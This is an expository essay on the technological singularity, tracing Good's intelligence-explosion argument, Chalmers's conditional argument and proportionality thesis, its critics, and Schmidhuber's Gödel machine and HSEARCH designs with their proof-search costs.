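# Is the Singularity a Hypothesis or a Practical Theory of Self-Improving Machines?

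## What the dispute is about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become better than people at designing machines, then create even better designers, and intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. For decades the idea circulated mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Since about 2010, philosophers, computer scientists and economists have also debated it, and much of their disagreement is about what kind of claim it is. Some treat it as a hypothesis about what would happen if certain machines existed. Others think self-improving machines are already a subject for theory, meaning that someone can describe how such a machine works, build a version of it, or measure whether the process is under way.

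### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

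The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the reasoning behind that conclusion in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is then better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one would be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If each machine does what it is capable of doing, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

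These steps leave open how large each gain is and how long it takes. A series of machines, each slightly better than the last by smaller and smaller margins, would satisfy them, and nobody would call it an explosion. Good did not discuss that case, but he did consider the gap between a machine that equals people and one that surpasses them. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there are easier ways to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence for double the cost.

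Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that condition. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and correction, much as a child does, and he spent most of the paper on how such a network might store and recall meanings. But he warned that "no blueprint will be suggested", and he declined to guess what principles the ultraintelligent designers of later machines would use. So the founding text of the subject contains an argument that an explosion would happen and some theory of the machine that might start it, but no account of how the explosion would proceed.

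### The word "singularity"

Good's idea is now called the "singularity", a word he did not use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised it. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* under "Singularity", Vinge recalled first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition past which the world would go "far beyond our understanding". His worry was partly professional, because science fiction writers were finding that they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

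A decade later Vinge gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from intelligent computers, but also from large networks that "wake up", close interfaces between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. He called the event a singularity because it was a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge acknowledged that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word before him, in a conversation about ever-accelerating technology that Stanislaw Ulam later reported. But von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, while for Vinge the essence of the singularity was the creation of something smarter than people.

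Vinge quoted Good's argument and accepted it, but he stressed a limit on prediction rather than the mechanism Good had described. If human models fail beyond some point, no human theory can describe what lies past it, though one might still describe the approach. By 2007, uses of the term had diverged enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, sorted them into three schools (Yudkowsky, 2007). These were accelerating change, which Chalmers associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Vinge's "event horizon", and Good's intelligence explosion.

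Chalmers defined the senses of "singularity" a little differently. In the loose sense, it covers any situation in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. In the very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

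In the strict sense, which comes from mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite level. Suppose a machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor does the same in two years of its own subjective time. The second round then takes one year of calendar time, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Since each is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level before the four years are out. Chalmers thought such a process would deserve to be called a singularity.

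He did not expect it to occur, because the laws of physics as currently understood do not let speed double forever. But he concluded that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits on intelligence or speed, so a process that stopped at those limits could still end far above the human level. He also argued that a "speed explosion", in which faster computers help to design still faster ones, could happen without any rise in intelligence, and that intelligence could explode while speed stayed the same.

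Here, "singularity" has the core sense that Chalmers used throughout his paper. An intelligence explosion that levels off still counts as a singularity, but rapid technological change counts only if it involves machines that design better machines.

### Recursive self-improvement

Most recent discussion uses another term, recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. Chalmers's core sense does not separate the end state from the process. People use RSI to mean quite different things, though, and some of their disagreements about whether it has begun are about the definition.

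Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, used it narrowly. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his description of a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. As Zhang and colleagues read him, improvement counts as recursive only when it expands the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at ordinary tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, uses human history as an example of self-improvement that was not recursive in this sense. People have made enormous progress over some fifty thousand years by handing on knowledge and tools, but they have had the same kind of brain throughout.

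Yudkowsky's early usage also specified which system does the improving. According to Simon Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky in 2008 meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. A company that uses this year's model to help build next year's doesn't meet that condition, because the old model stays unchanged. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes the same distinction between "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, and "hard" RSI, in which a system re-engineers itself while keeping its memories and goals.

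Either of the two conditions can hold without the other. A program might rewrite its own code and become no better at rewriting. Each in a line of separate models might be a better AI researcher than the last, even if none of them changed its own code. Good's argument requires only that skill at design keeps growing from one machine to the next. He mentioned a self-improving machine only in answer to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Good pointed out that such a machine could still gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment.

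The term RSI is now commonly used in a much broader sense than Yudkowsky's. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that everyone takes RSI to involve feedback in which models' abilities affect how models improve. Some people use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Under the broadest definition, an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code is taking part in RSI. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on security policy, therefore takes up the separate question of how to tell routine AI development from genuine RSI.

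Different definitions of RSI explain some statements that look contradictory but could all be factually correct. According to the overview *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems, and many observers replied that coding agents still depend on human engineers to organise, direct and evaluate the larger effort. Zhang and colleagues, whose definition is close to Yudkowsky's, wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own underlying capacity to improve.

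In this report, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round of improvement. One program rewriting itself would qualify, and so would a laboratory whose models do a growing share of its research. AI help alone does not qualify, because if each new model were only as useful to its makers as the one before, the feedback would not grow.

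### The exchange between Chalmers and Schmidhuber

Academics mostly ignored the idea until Chalmers took it up. He spoke about it at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and published his long article the following year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He observed that Good had been an eminent academic, but that few had appreciated the 1965 paper at the time and later discussion had gone on largely outside universities. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put scholars off. He thought it possible to reason about speculative matters "with at least a modicum of rigour", and he set out the argument as premises and a conclusion so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In outline, the argument is that, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities, human-level AI will arrive, it will lead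 to AI above the human level, and that will lead to AI far above it.

The replies filled two special issues. Uziel Awret, the guest editor, writes in *Introduction* (2012) that the project began at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed that the topic suited the journal. He gathered more than twenty commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, economists, science fiction writers and others. The commentators disagreed about nearly everything. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that a computer could emulate the brain. The economist Robin Hanson accepted the premises but rested the case for human-level AI more on long-run economic trends than on Good's recursion. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander suspected that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines, a possibility that Good's steps leave open.

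In a commentary in the first of the two issues, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that philosophers were discussing the singularity as though there were no mathematical theory of programs that improve themselves. He had spent years working on that theory, including a design called the Gödel machine. He thought much of the relevant theory was already in print, which fairly directly contradicted Chalmers's claim that the main obstacle to human-level AI was software and that no one had "come close" to finding the right algorithms.

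Chalmers and Schmidhuber both took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Chalmers thought it would be among the most important events in the planet's history, and that even a small chance of it justified careful thought. They disagreed about what the claim should rest on. Chalmers thought general premises about intelligence and design could support it, whatever form the machines eventually took. Schmidhuber wanted discussion to start from actual specifications of self-improving programs.

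### Three questions and four views

The dispute involves three questions that writers often conflate: whether an intelligence explosion is possible, whether any theory describes how one would work, and whether evidence shows one happening. Answering one settles less about the others than it may seem to.

Good argued that self-improving machines were more than just possible, but said openly that he had no blueprint. A theory has to supply what he left out by specifying what changes from one round of improvement to the next, how the system or its makers can tell that a change is an improvement, and how a gain in one round affects the size and speed of the next. Someone could specify all of this precisely for a machine that nobody can build, in which case there would be a theory but no machine to observe.

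Evidence can also come before theory, since measuring AI's contribution to research does not require a theory of the singularity. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, credited Claude in May 2026 with writing 80% of its merged code. He also describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI assistance. This doubling of the pace is equally consistent with the early stage of an intelligence explosion and with a tool that speeds research up once and then leaves it at the new rate.

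Chalmers holds that an argument from general premises can establish that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, without explaining how anyone would build it. Schmidhuber holds that the theory of self-improving machines already exists and that serious discussion should start there. Sceptics reply that neither an argument nor a design on paper shows that real systems can keep improving themselves. Economists who study research and growth treat the dispute as a measurable question of whether each advance in AI speeds up further advances more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows them down.

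## Chalmers's view that a conditional argument is enough

Chalmers attached a time limit and a condition to each of the three premises of his argument. The premises are that human-level AI will arrive before long, AI above that level soon after, and AI far above it soon after that, in each case "absent defeaters". The conclusion, that superintelligence will arrive before too long, carries the same condition. He therefore claimed only that a singularity will happen unless a defeater prevents it, and he thought that claim was strong enough to be interesting even though nobody knew how to build the machines.

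### What the premises mean

In Chalmers's terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose long periods out of caution because Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

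The time limits help answer an objection from Hanson, who argued that the conclusion was too weak to be significant because human intelligence is already growing and would reach the same level eventually. Average IQ scores, for example, have risen by about three points a decade. In his 2012 reply to the commentators, Chalmers pointed out that this rate would add 90 points in three centuries, which might bring people to AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

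A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, and motivational ones, in which people or machines don't want to build a successor or actively stop others from building one. He thought motivational defeaters were more likely. But when he discussed a ban on building such machines with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not attempt one, because a foreign power might then build them first.

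The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and complained that he would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Pigliucci also objected that saying something will happen unless something stops it claims very little. The published paper deals with much of this. It contains the definitions above, and it does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater. If human-level machines tried to design better ones but weren't clever enough, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

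Part of the complaint still holds, though. Chalmers conceded that a lack of resources could be classed either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. If progress stalled for lack of computing power, his supporters could say that a defeater had intervened, his critics could say that a premise had failed, and the definitions would not settle who was right. Chalmers also defines AI+ and AI++ by comparison with people and mice, without any scale of intelligence on which to place them, which causes more trouble at the third premise.

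### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One argument is that the brain, like every other organ, is a machine, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI. Some philosophers reply that it would lack consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers disagreed, but he also made the objection irrelevant by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. Machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

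The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might be so hard to evolve that it has appeared only a few times in the universe. Anyone who wonders about the question would still live in one of those places, so human existence may be weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Chalmers thought the argument still had some force, partly because intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses. But in 2012 he based the premise mainly on emulation, with this argument as secondary support.

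In estimating how long emulation would take, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, another century to add any important structure still missing, and a third century to simulate the body and its surroundings. He thought these figures reasonable but admitted that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

For the second premise, he relied on what he called extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because once it has produced an AI, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Human reproduction, currently the standard way to make human-level intelligence, does not seem to be extendible, since, as Chalmers noted, better sex does not produce babies who are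 geniuses.

Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, since past a certain point a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy of a human mind. This is awkward for Chalmers, who came to rely on emulation for the first premise. He suggested that emulated researchers running on fast hardware, or experiments on emulated brains, would help people find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it is an extra step, and he offered less support for it than for emulation itself. Machine learning, which he listed as another possible route to AI, needs no such step, and the leading AI systems of 2026 were all built with it.

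### The proportionality thesis

The third premise covers the step from AI+ to AI++, where the intelligence explosion occurs. Chalmers supported it with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his 2012 reply, he stated the thesis more precisely. Among systems of a certain class, if one system is more intelligent than another by δ, then the best system it can design is also more intelligent, by δ, than the best the other can design.

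Chalmers defined δ as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. A later system counts as the next generation only if it is more intelligent than its own creator by at least δ.

The induction starts with the human designers, whose intelligence is I₀, and the first AI+, whose intelligence is I₁. Let δ = I₁ − I₀. Let D₀ be the intelligence of the best system the humans can design, and D₁ that of the best system the first AI+ can design. The humans designed the first AI+, so D₀ is at least I₁. The first AI+ is more intelligent than the humans by δ, so by the proportionality thesis D₁ is at least D₀ + δ, and so at least I₁ + δ. The first AI+ can therefore design a successor that exceeds it by at least δ. Absent defeaters, it does, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. After n generations, intelligence is at least I₀ + nδ, which passes any finite level if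 n is large enough.

Chalmers also allowed δ to be a ratio. Suppose that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, and that each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer. Then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1^49 is a little over 100. If each system is only 1% more intelligent, it takes 463 generations.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. In principle, the series could even begin with a system far below the human level, provided that it was good enough at making improvements. But the definition of δ guarantees only the first step. Every later step depends on the claim that a gain in intelligence carries over in full to the ability to design, which Chalmers called the "most crucial assumption in the argument".

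Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that a 10% gain in intellectual abilities would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation by much more than 10%. He compared Alan Turing with an average person. The gap in their design abilities was relatively small, he suggested, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison shows that small differences between designers can have large effects, but it gives less support to the thesis, which concerns how intelligent the designed system is. Turing's computer was enormously important, but it was not more intelligent than Turing, and it did not design a better computer.

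Chalmers printed a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in the audience suggested at one of his talks, at Berkeley. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers replied that it is far from clear that anyone can train a superteacher. He also said that a proportionality thesis probably fails for teaching, since pupils of a teacher who is 10% better need not become 10% better teachers themselves. The limits of the human brain may also bring diminishing returns. He thought a defender of Good's argument could argue that designing AI is different in these respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's conclusion plausible.

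### An argument without a theory of the machine

The induction does not depend on how one machine designs the next. The first AI+ might program, train or evolve its successor, and the successor might use a method no human has thought of. Chalmers expected methods to change because more intelligent systems would keep finding better ones. Aleksander objected that designing a mind above the human level would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people could emulate a brain by brute force without much theoretical understanding, then gain that understanding by experimenting on the emulation.

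Chalmers even removed the assumption that there is a single quantity called intelligence. He argued that he needed only some capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that people can create systems with more of it than they have, and that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it still. Programming ability might be an example. If some other capacity H that people care about, such as a kind of scientific reasoning, rises when G rises far enough, then H will explode too. A singularity could then fail to happen because no capacity amplifies itself, because the one that does is unconnected to any capacity people care about, or because of a defeater. Pigliucci objected that G was unspecified, but Chalmers had left it open on purpose, so that the argument would apply to whatever capacity turned out to have the right property.

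He counted this generality as a strength. Researchers who pioneered new AI methods had repeatedly made optimistic predictions that failed, and an argument tied to one method would fail if that method did. Chalmers only partly succeeded in getting opponents to say which premise they rejected. By his own count in 2012, seven of the commentators were wholehearted sceptics, and only three of them argued with the premises in detail.

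Chalmers did know of work on self-improving programs. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, he cited Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, programs designed to rewrite themselves once they have proved that a rewrite is useful. He called them a theoretical example of a self-improving system below the human level, but noted that nobody had implemented them and that using them as a path to AI faced large practical obstacles.

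Chalmers replied in one paragraph to Schmidhuber's complaint that philosophers were ignoring this theory. He wrote that he lacked the expertise to assess the Gödel machine fully, that experience is a reason for caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks, and that he was hesitant because "implementation of Gödel machines lags so far behind the theory". He asked for evidence that an implementation powerful enough to start an intelligence explosion was likely to be practical within, say, the next century.

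That is a fair question to put to someone who says the machines are nearly here. But Schmidhuber had also said that discussion should start from the existing theory, and a theory can be informative about self-improvement even if nobody can run the program it describes. Chalmers did not respond to that point. He also asked Schmidhuber for a kind of evidence that his own argument lacks, since he had no implementation either. Chalmers had claimed less, though, because he had not said that any particular design would work.

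### Shrinking gains and hard problems

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the three sceptics who challenged the premises, thought simple mathematics showed that the step to AI++ failed. As Chalmers quotes him, a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". In Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, one generation is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next is 5% more intelligent than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, however long the series continues, but none is more than about 21% above the starting point.

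Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition under which each generation must exceed the last by at least δ. Gains that shrink towards zero eventually fall below δ. This is correct, but gains could still shrink in this way, in which case the proportionality thesis would be false and the series of generations would stop. Chalmers accepted that one could question the thesis. He said that its success, and perhaps the prospects for a full singularity, might depend largely on such issues, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on them. The philosopher David Thorstad later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

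McDermott also had a more technical objection. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast general method. If they are right and McDermott's theorem holds, the second premise loses its support.

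Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, agreed that P probably does not equal NP but denied that this matters. McDermott's formal version requires each round of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, with the size growing each round. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to outperform humans by a huge margin, and humans can't solve all those problems quickly either. Muehlhauser sent McDermott the rebuttal and reported that McDermott agreed with it.

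The rebuttal did not cover everything McDermott had said, since he had also doubted that any method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument relies on extendible methods only in the second premise, where a small improvement is enough to get from AI to AI+. The third premise, he said, does not require a single method that leads all the way to AI++.

Chalmers had a fallback in case intelligence does level off. If human minds already use close to the best possible algorithms, machines could still be much faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieved in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thought it would be many levels beyond people, though not quite as far as people are beyond mice. But in 2010 he had assumed that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Under that assumption,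 such a being would have many of the effects of a singularity but would not count as one.

### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), agreed with nearly everything Chalmers had written but thought Chalmers had avoided the question of what intelligence is. Suppose a society of intelligent programs lives in a simulated world, and its computers keep getting faster. If the programs and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the programs' affairs become too fast to follow, and eventually can't distinguish them from noise. Speed has exploded, but neither group has observed an explosion of intelligence. Chalmers was more optimistic about detecting one, because he expected that some processes would stay at the old speed and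 allow a comparison, and that better algorithms would make a difference the inhabitants could see.

Hutter used a formal measure of intelligence that he had developed with Shane Legg to say what else might explode. It scores an agent from zero to one by its expected performance across all the environments it might face, with more weight given to simpler environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run AIXI, so real machines could only approach its score. Taken at face value, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

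Whether intelligence explodes depends on the scale used to measure it, as Hutter showed with an imaginary world that contains only chess. There is a perfect way to play chess, and if perfect play scores 1, the score of a program that keeps improving approaches 1 and does not explode. But if I is the program's score on this scale, one can also measure the program by 1/(1 − I), which goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter thought the original scale more sensible, since a program that scores 1 does not seem infinitely more intelligent than one that scores slightly less.

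His example creates a problem for δ. Suppose three successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. On the original scale the gains are 0.09 and 0.009, which is McDermott's shrinking series. On the other scale the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, so each is ten times as intelligent as the last. They meet Chalmers's requirement of a minimum step only on the second scale. Chalmers had seen that a change of scale could make the argument succeed or fail, and he restricted the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing humans with each other and with animals, and it is hard to see how they would settle whether one machine far above the human level exceeds another by as much as the first AI+ exceeded its makers.

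An upper limit on intelligence might not matter much if humans are far below it. Hutter doubted that humans are already close to that limit, but said he could not rule it out. Chalmers argued that it would be surprising if evolution had come near the limit so recently. That is a reason to expect that AI has room to improve beyond the human level, but how large each improvement would be is a separate question.

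### The missing value of δ

Chalmers never estimated δ. He defined it as the gap between the first AI+ and its creators, so nobody can measure it until such a system exists and people agree on a scale. The induction works for any fixed δ that represents a gain, however small. This makes the argument general, but it leaves open whether the rise to superintelligence would be quick enough to count as an explosion.

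Time does not appear in the proportionality thesis. To get from "eventually" to "soon after", Chalmers separately assumed that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain and so complete each step sooner. If every generation took a year, gains of 10% per generation would reach 100 times the human level in 49 years, roughly within his "decades". Gains of 1% would take 463 years, or about nine years if each generation took only a week.

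## Schmidhuber's view that a theory of self-improving machines already exists

Good declined to offer a blueprint for his ultraintelligent machine, and Chalmers argued that the case for a singularity did not need one. In his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, Schmidhuber claimed that a "blueprint" of universal AI already existed. He meant a group of mathematically specified problem solvers that work on any well-defined task and are, in a precise sense, the best possible. The first is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer can run. The second, HSEARCH, also Hutter's, is an ordinary program that solves any well-specified problem almost as fast as the fastest provably correct method, apart from start-up time. The third is Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine, the only one that rewrites itself. In an updated version of an earlier essay on the future of AI, Schmidhuber (2012) wrote that such results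 had turned AI into "a real formal science".

### From testing changes to proving them

Schmidhuber had worked on self-improvement since he was a student. His 1987 diploma thesis in Munich extended genetic programming, which makes random changes to a population of programs and keeps those that do best. Normally a person writes the rules for making the changes, but in Schmidhuber's version, meta-genetic programming, those rules are also programs that evolve. The system was therefore meant to improve its own method of improvement, which is roughly what Yudkowsky later required of recursive self-improvement.

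In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that could modify the parts of themselves that made modifications. The success-story algorithm periodically checked these changes and undid any that had not led to faster reward. The learners worked, and one solved a task that was complex for its time. But they kept changes based only on results so far, and a change that helps at first may do harm later. A learner also can't properly compare options by trying them if the value of each depends on the rest of its life, because the first trial would last that long. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that a machine should instead prove that a change is worth making before making it.

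### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine is a computer that runs once, for T time steps, during which it takes in information, acts on its surroundings and receives numerical rewards. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that justify rewriting the software.

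The proof searcher starts from axioms, formal statements that it takes as given. Some specify how each hardware instruction changes memory. Others state the rewards and costs, the designer's assumptions about the environment, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. Still others describe the machine's own initial software, bit by bit. A program can contain a full description of itself because, as programmers have long known, a program can be written to print its own text.

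The remaining axioms define the machine's goal as a utility function, u. A typical choice is the expected sum of all rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the expected value under the assumptions about the environment. The machine could have used the time it spends on proofs to earn rewards, so u accounts for the rewards lost to the search.

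The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a proof and a program called *switchprog* that would overwrite some or all of the current software. The machine runs *switchprog* only if the proof ends in a "target theorem" of this form:

u(run *switchprog* at time t₁) > u(continue with the present software at time t₁)

It also checks that t₁ has not already passed. A rewrite can change anything except a few variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It can replace the problem solver, the axioms or the proof searcher. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the replacement is better according to the old one.

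Schmidhuber pointed out that if the machine finds a way to run one of the proof searcher's subroutines twice as fast, it may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worth the few steps needed to install it. The machine only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either value. He also imagined a machine with a 100-year life that proves it will gain more total utility if it spends ten of those years building faster hardware.

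### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A program that accepts every small gain can get stuck, because a change that helps now may rule out a larger improvement later. Schmidhuber proved that this cannot happen to a Gödel machine, whose rewrites are "globally optimal". If the machine does not switch, its proof searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite later, so the utility of continuing includes any gain from waiting. A proof that switching now is better than continuing therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for another rewrite.

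Schmidhuber gave a similar answer when people asked what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account its effects on all later rewrites. He therefore saw no need for a separate theory of how a machine improves its method of self-improvement.

The guarantee of global optimality is only relative to the axioms, utility function and proof searcher that the machine starts with. If the machine will run for ten years and its searcher would need a million years to find a major improvement, a rewrite that saves one step in a billion could be globally optimal, because the searcher would find nothing better in time. The theorem also holds for a machine that never rewrites anything because it never finds a proof, so whether a Gödel machine would improve at all depends on how long its search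 takes.

### HSEARCH and the cost of finding a proof

The amount of computation proof search requires is easiest to see in HSEARCH, the most closely related earlier design. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) described how HSEARCH works and derived an explicit limit on its running time.

Given a formal specification of a problem, HSEARCH runs three processes at once. The first uses 10% of the computing time to search through all possible proofs, shortest first, for proofs that some program p solves the problem within some time bound t_p. The second uses another 10% to calculate those bounds for the current input and find which of the programs discovered so far should finish soonest. The third uses the remaining 80% to run that program, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, switching to a faster program whenever the second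 process finds one.

Let p be any program that provably solves the problem within the bound t_p. For every input x, the total time that HSEARCH takes is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

The numbers d_p and c_p depend on the program p but not on the input x. The limit holds for every such program, including programs that nobody has discovered. Hutter's example was multiplying two n × n matrices. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. Nobody knew whether any method needed only about n² log n steps. If such a method exists, and so does a proof that it works, then HSEARCH takes at most about five times as long as that method for large enough matrices, even if nobody ever finds the method.

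This is a remarkable theorem, but the factor of 5 has almost no practical importance compared with c_p, which is the cost of finding the proof about p. Hutter estimated it as

c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²)

where L is the length of the proof in bits and O(L²) stands for a quantity that grows like L². The cost is exponential because the number of possible proofs doubles with every extra bit. Even if the other factors are left out, a proof of 1,000 bits costs 2^1000 steps, or about 10^301. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, about two lines of print. A proof that a useful program is both correct and fast would probably be much longer, and for one of 10,000 characters the figure is about 10^24,000.

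Schmidhuber has cited a physical limit on computing, usually credited to Hans Bremermann, of roughly 10^51 operations per second per kilogram of matter. The observable universe contains about 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. If all that matter had been computing at the limit since the universe began, it would have completed fewer than 10^122 operations, which is enough to go through all proofs of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters.

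Schmidhuber replies that c_p stays the same as problems get larger, so it becomes negligible for large enough problems. This is mathematically correct, but an overhead of 10^301 steps is negligible only if the problem itself takes far more than 10^301 steps to solve. No physical computer could solve such a problem by any method, so the reply doesn't apply to any problem that anyone will ever solve.

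Hutter suggested ways to reduce the computation required. If HSEARCH has to solve the same kind of problem for many inputs, it needs to search for proofs only once, but this helps only if the first search is feasible. A more promising idea is to use a better theorem prover, which could find proofs without going through them all. Hutter also mentioned, as a speculative possibility, special forms of proof that are exponentially faster to check and would reduce the constants to their logarithms, for example from 2^1000 to 1,000 in base 2.

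In his technical work, Schmidhuber didn't treat the constant as negligible either. He put the slowdowns hidden in methods like HSEARCH at typically far more than 10^1000, and he designed the Gödel machine partly to overcome them. A Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, which HSEARCH can never do, but it has to use its original searcher to find the proof for the first replacement.

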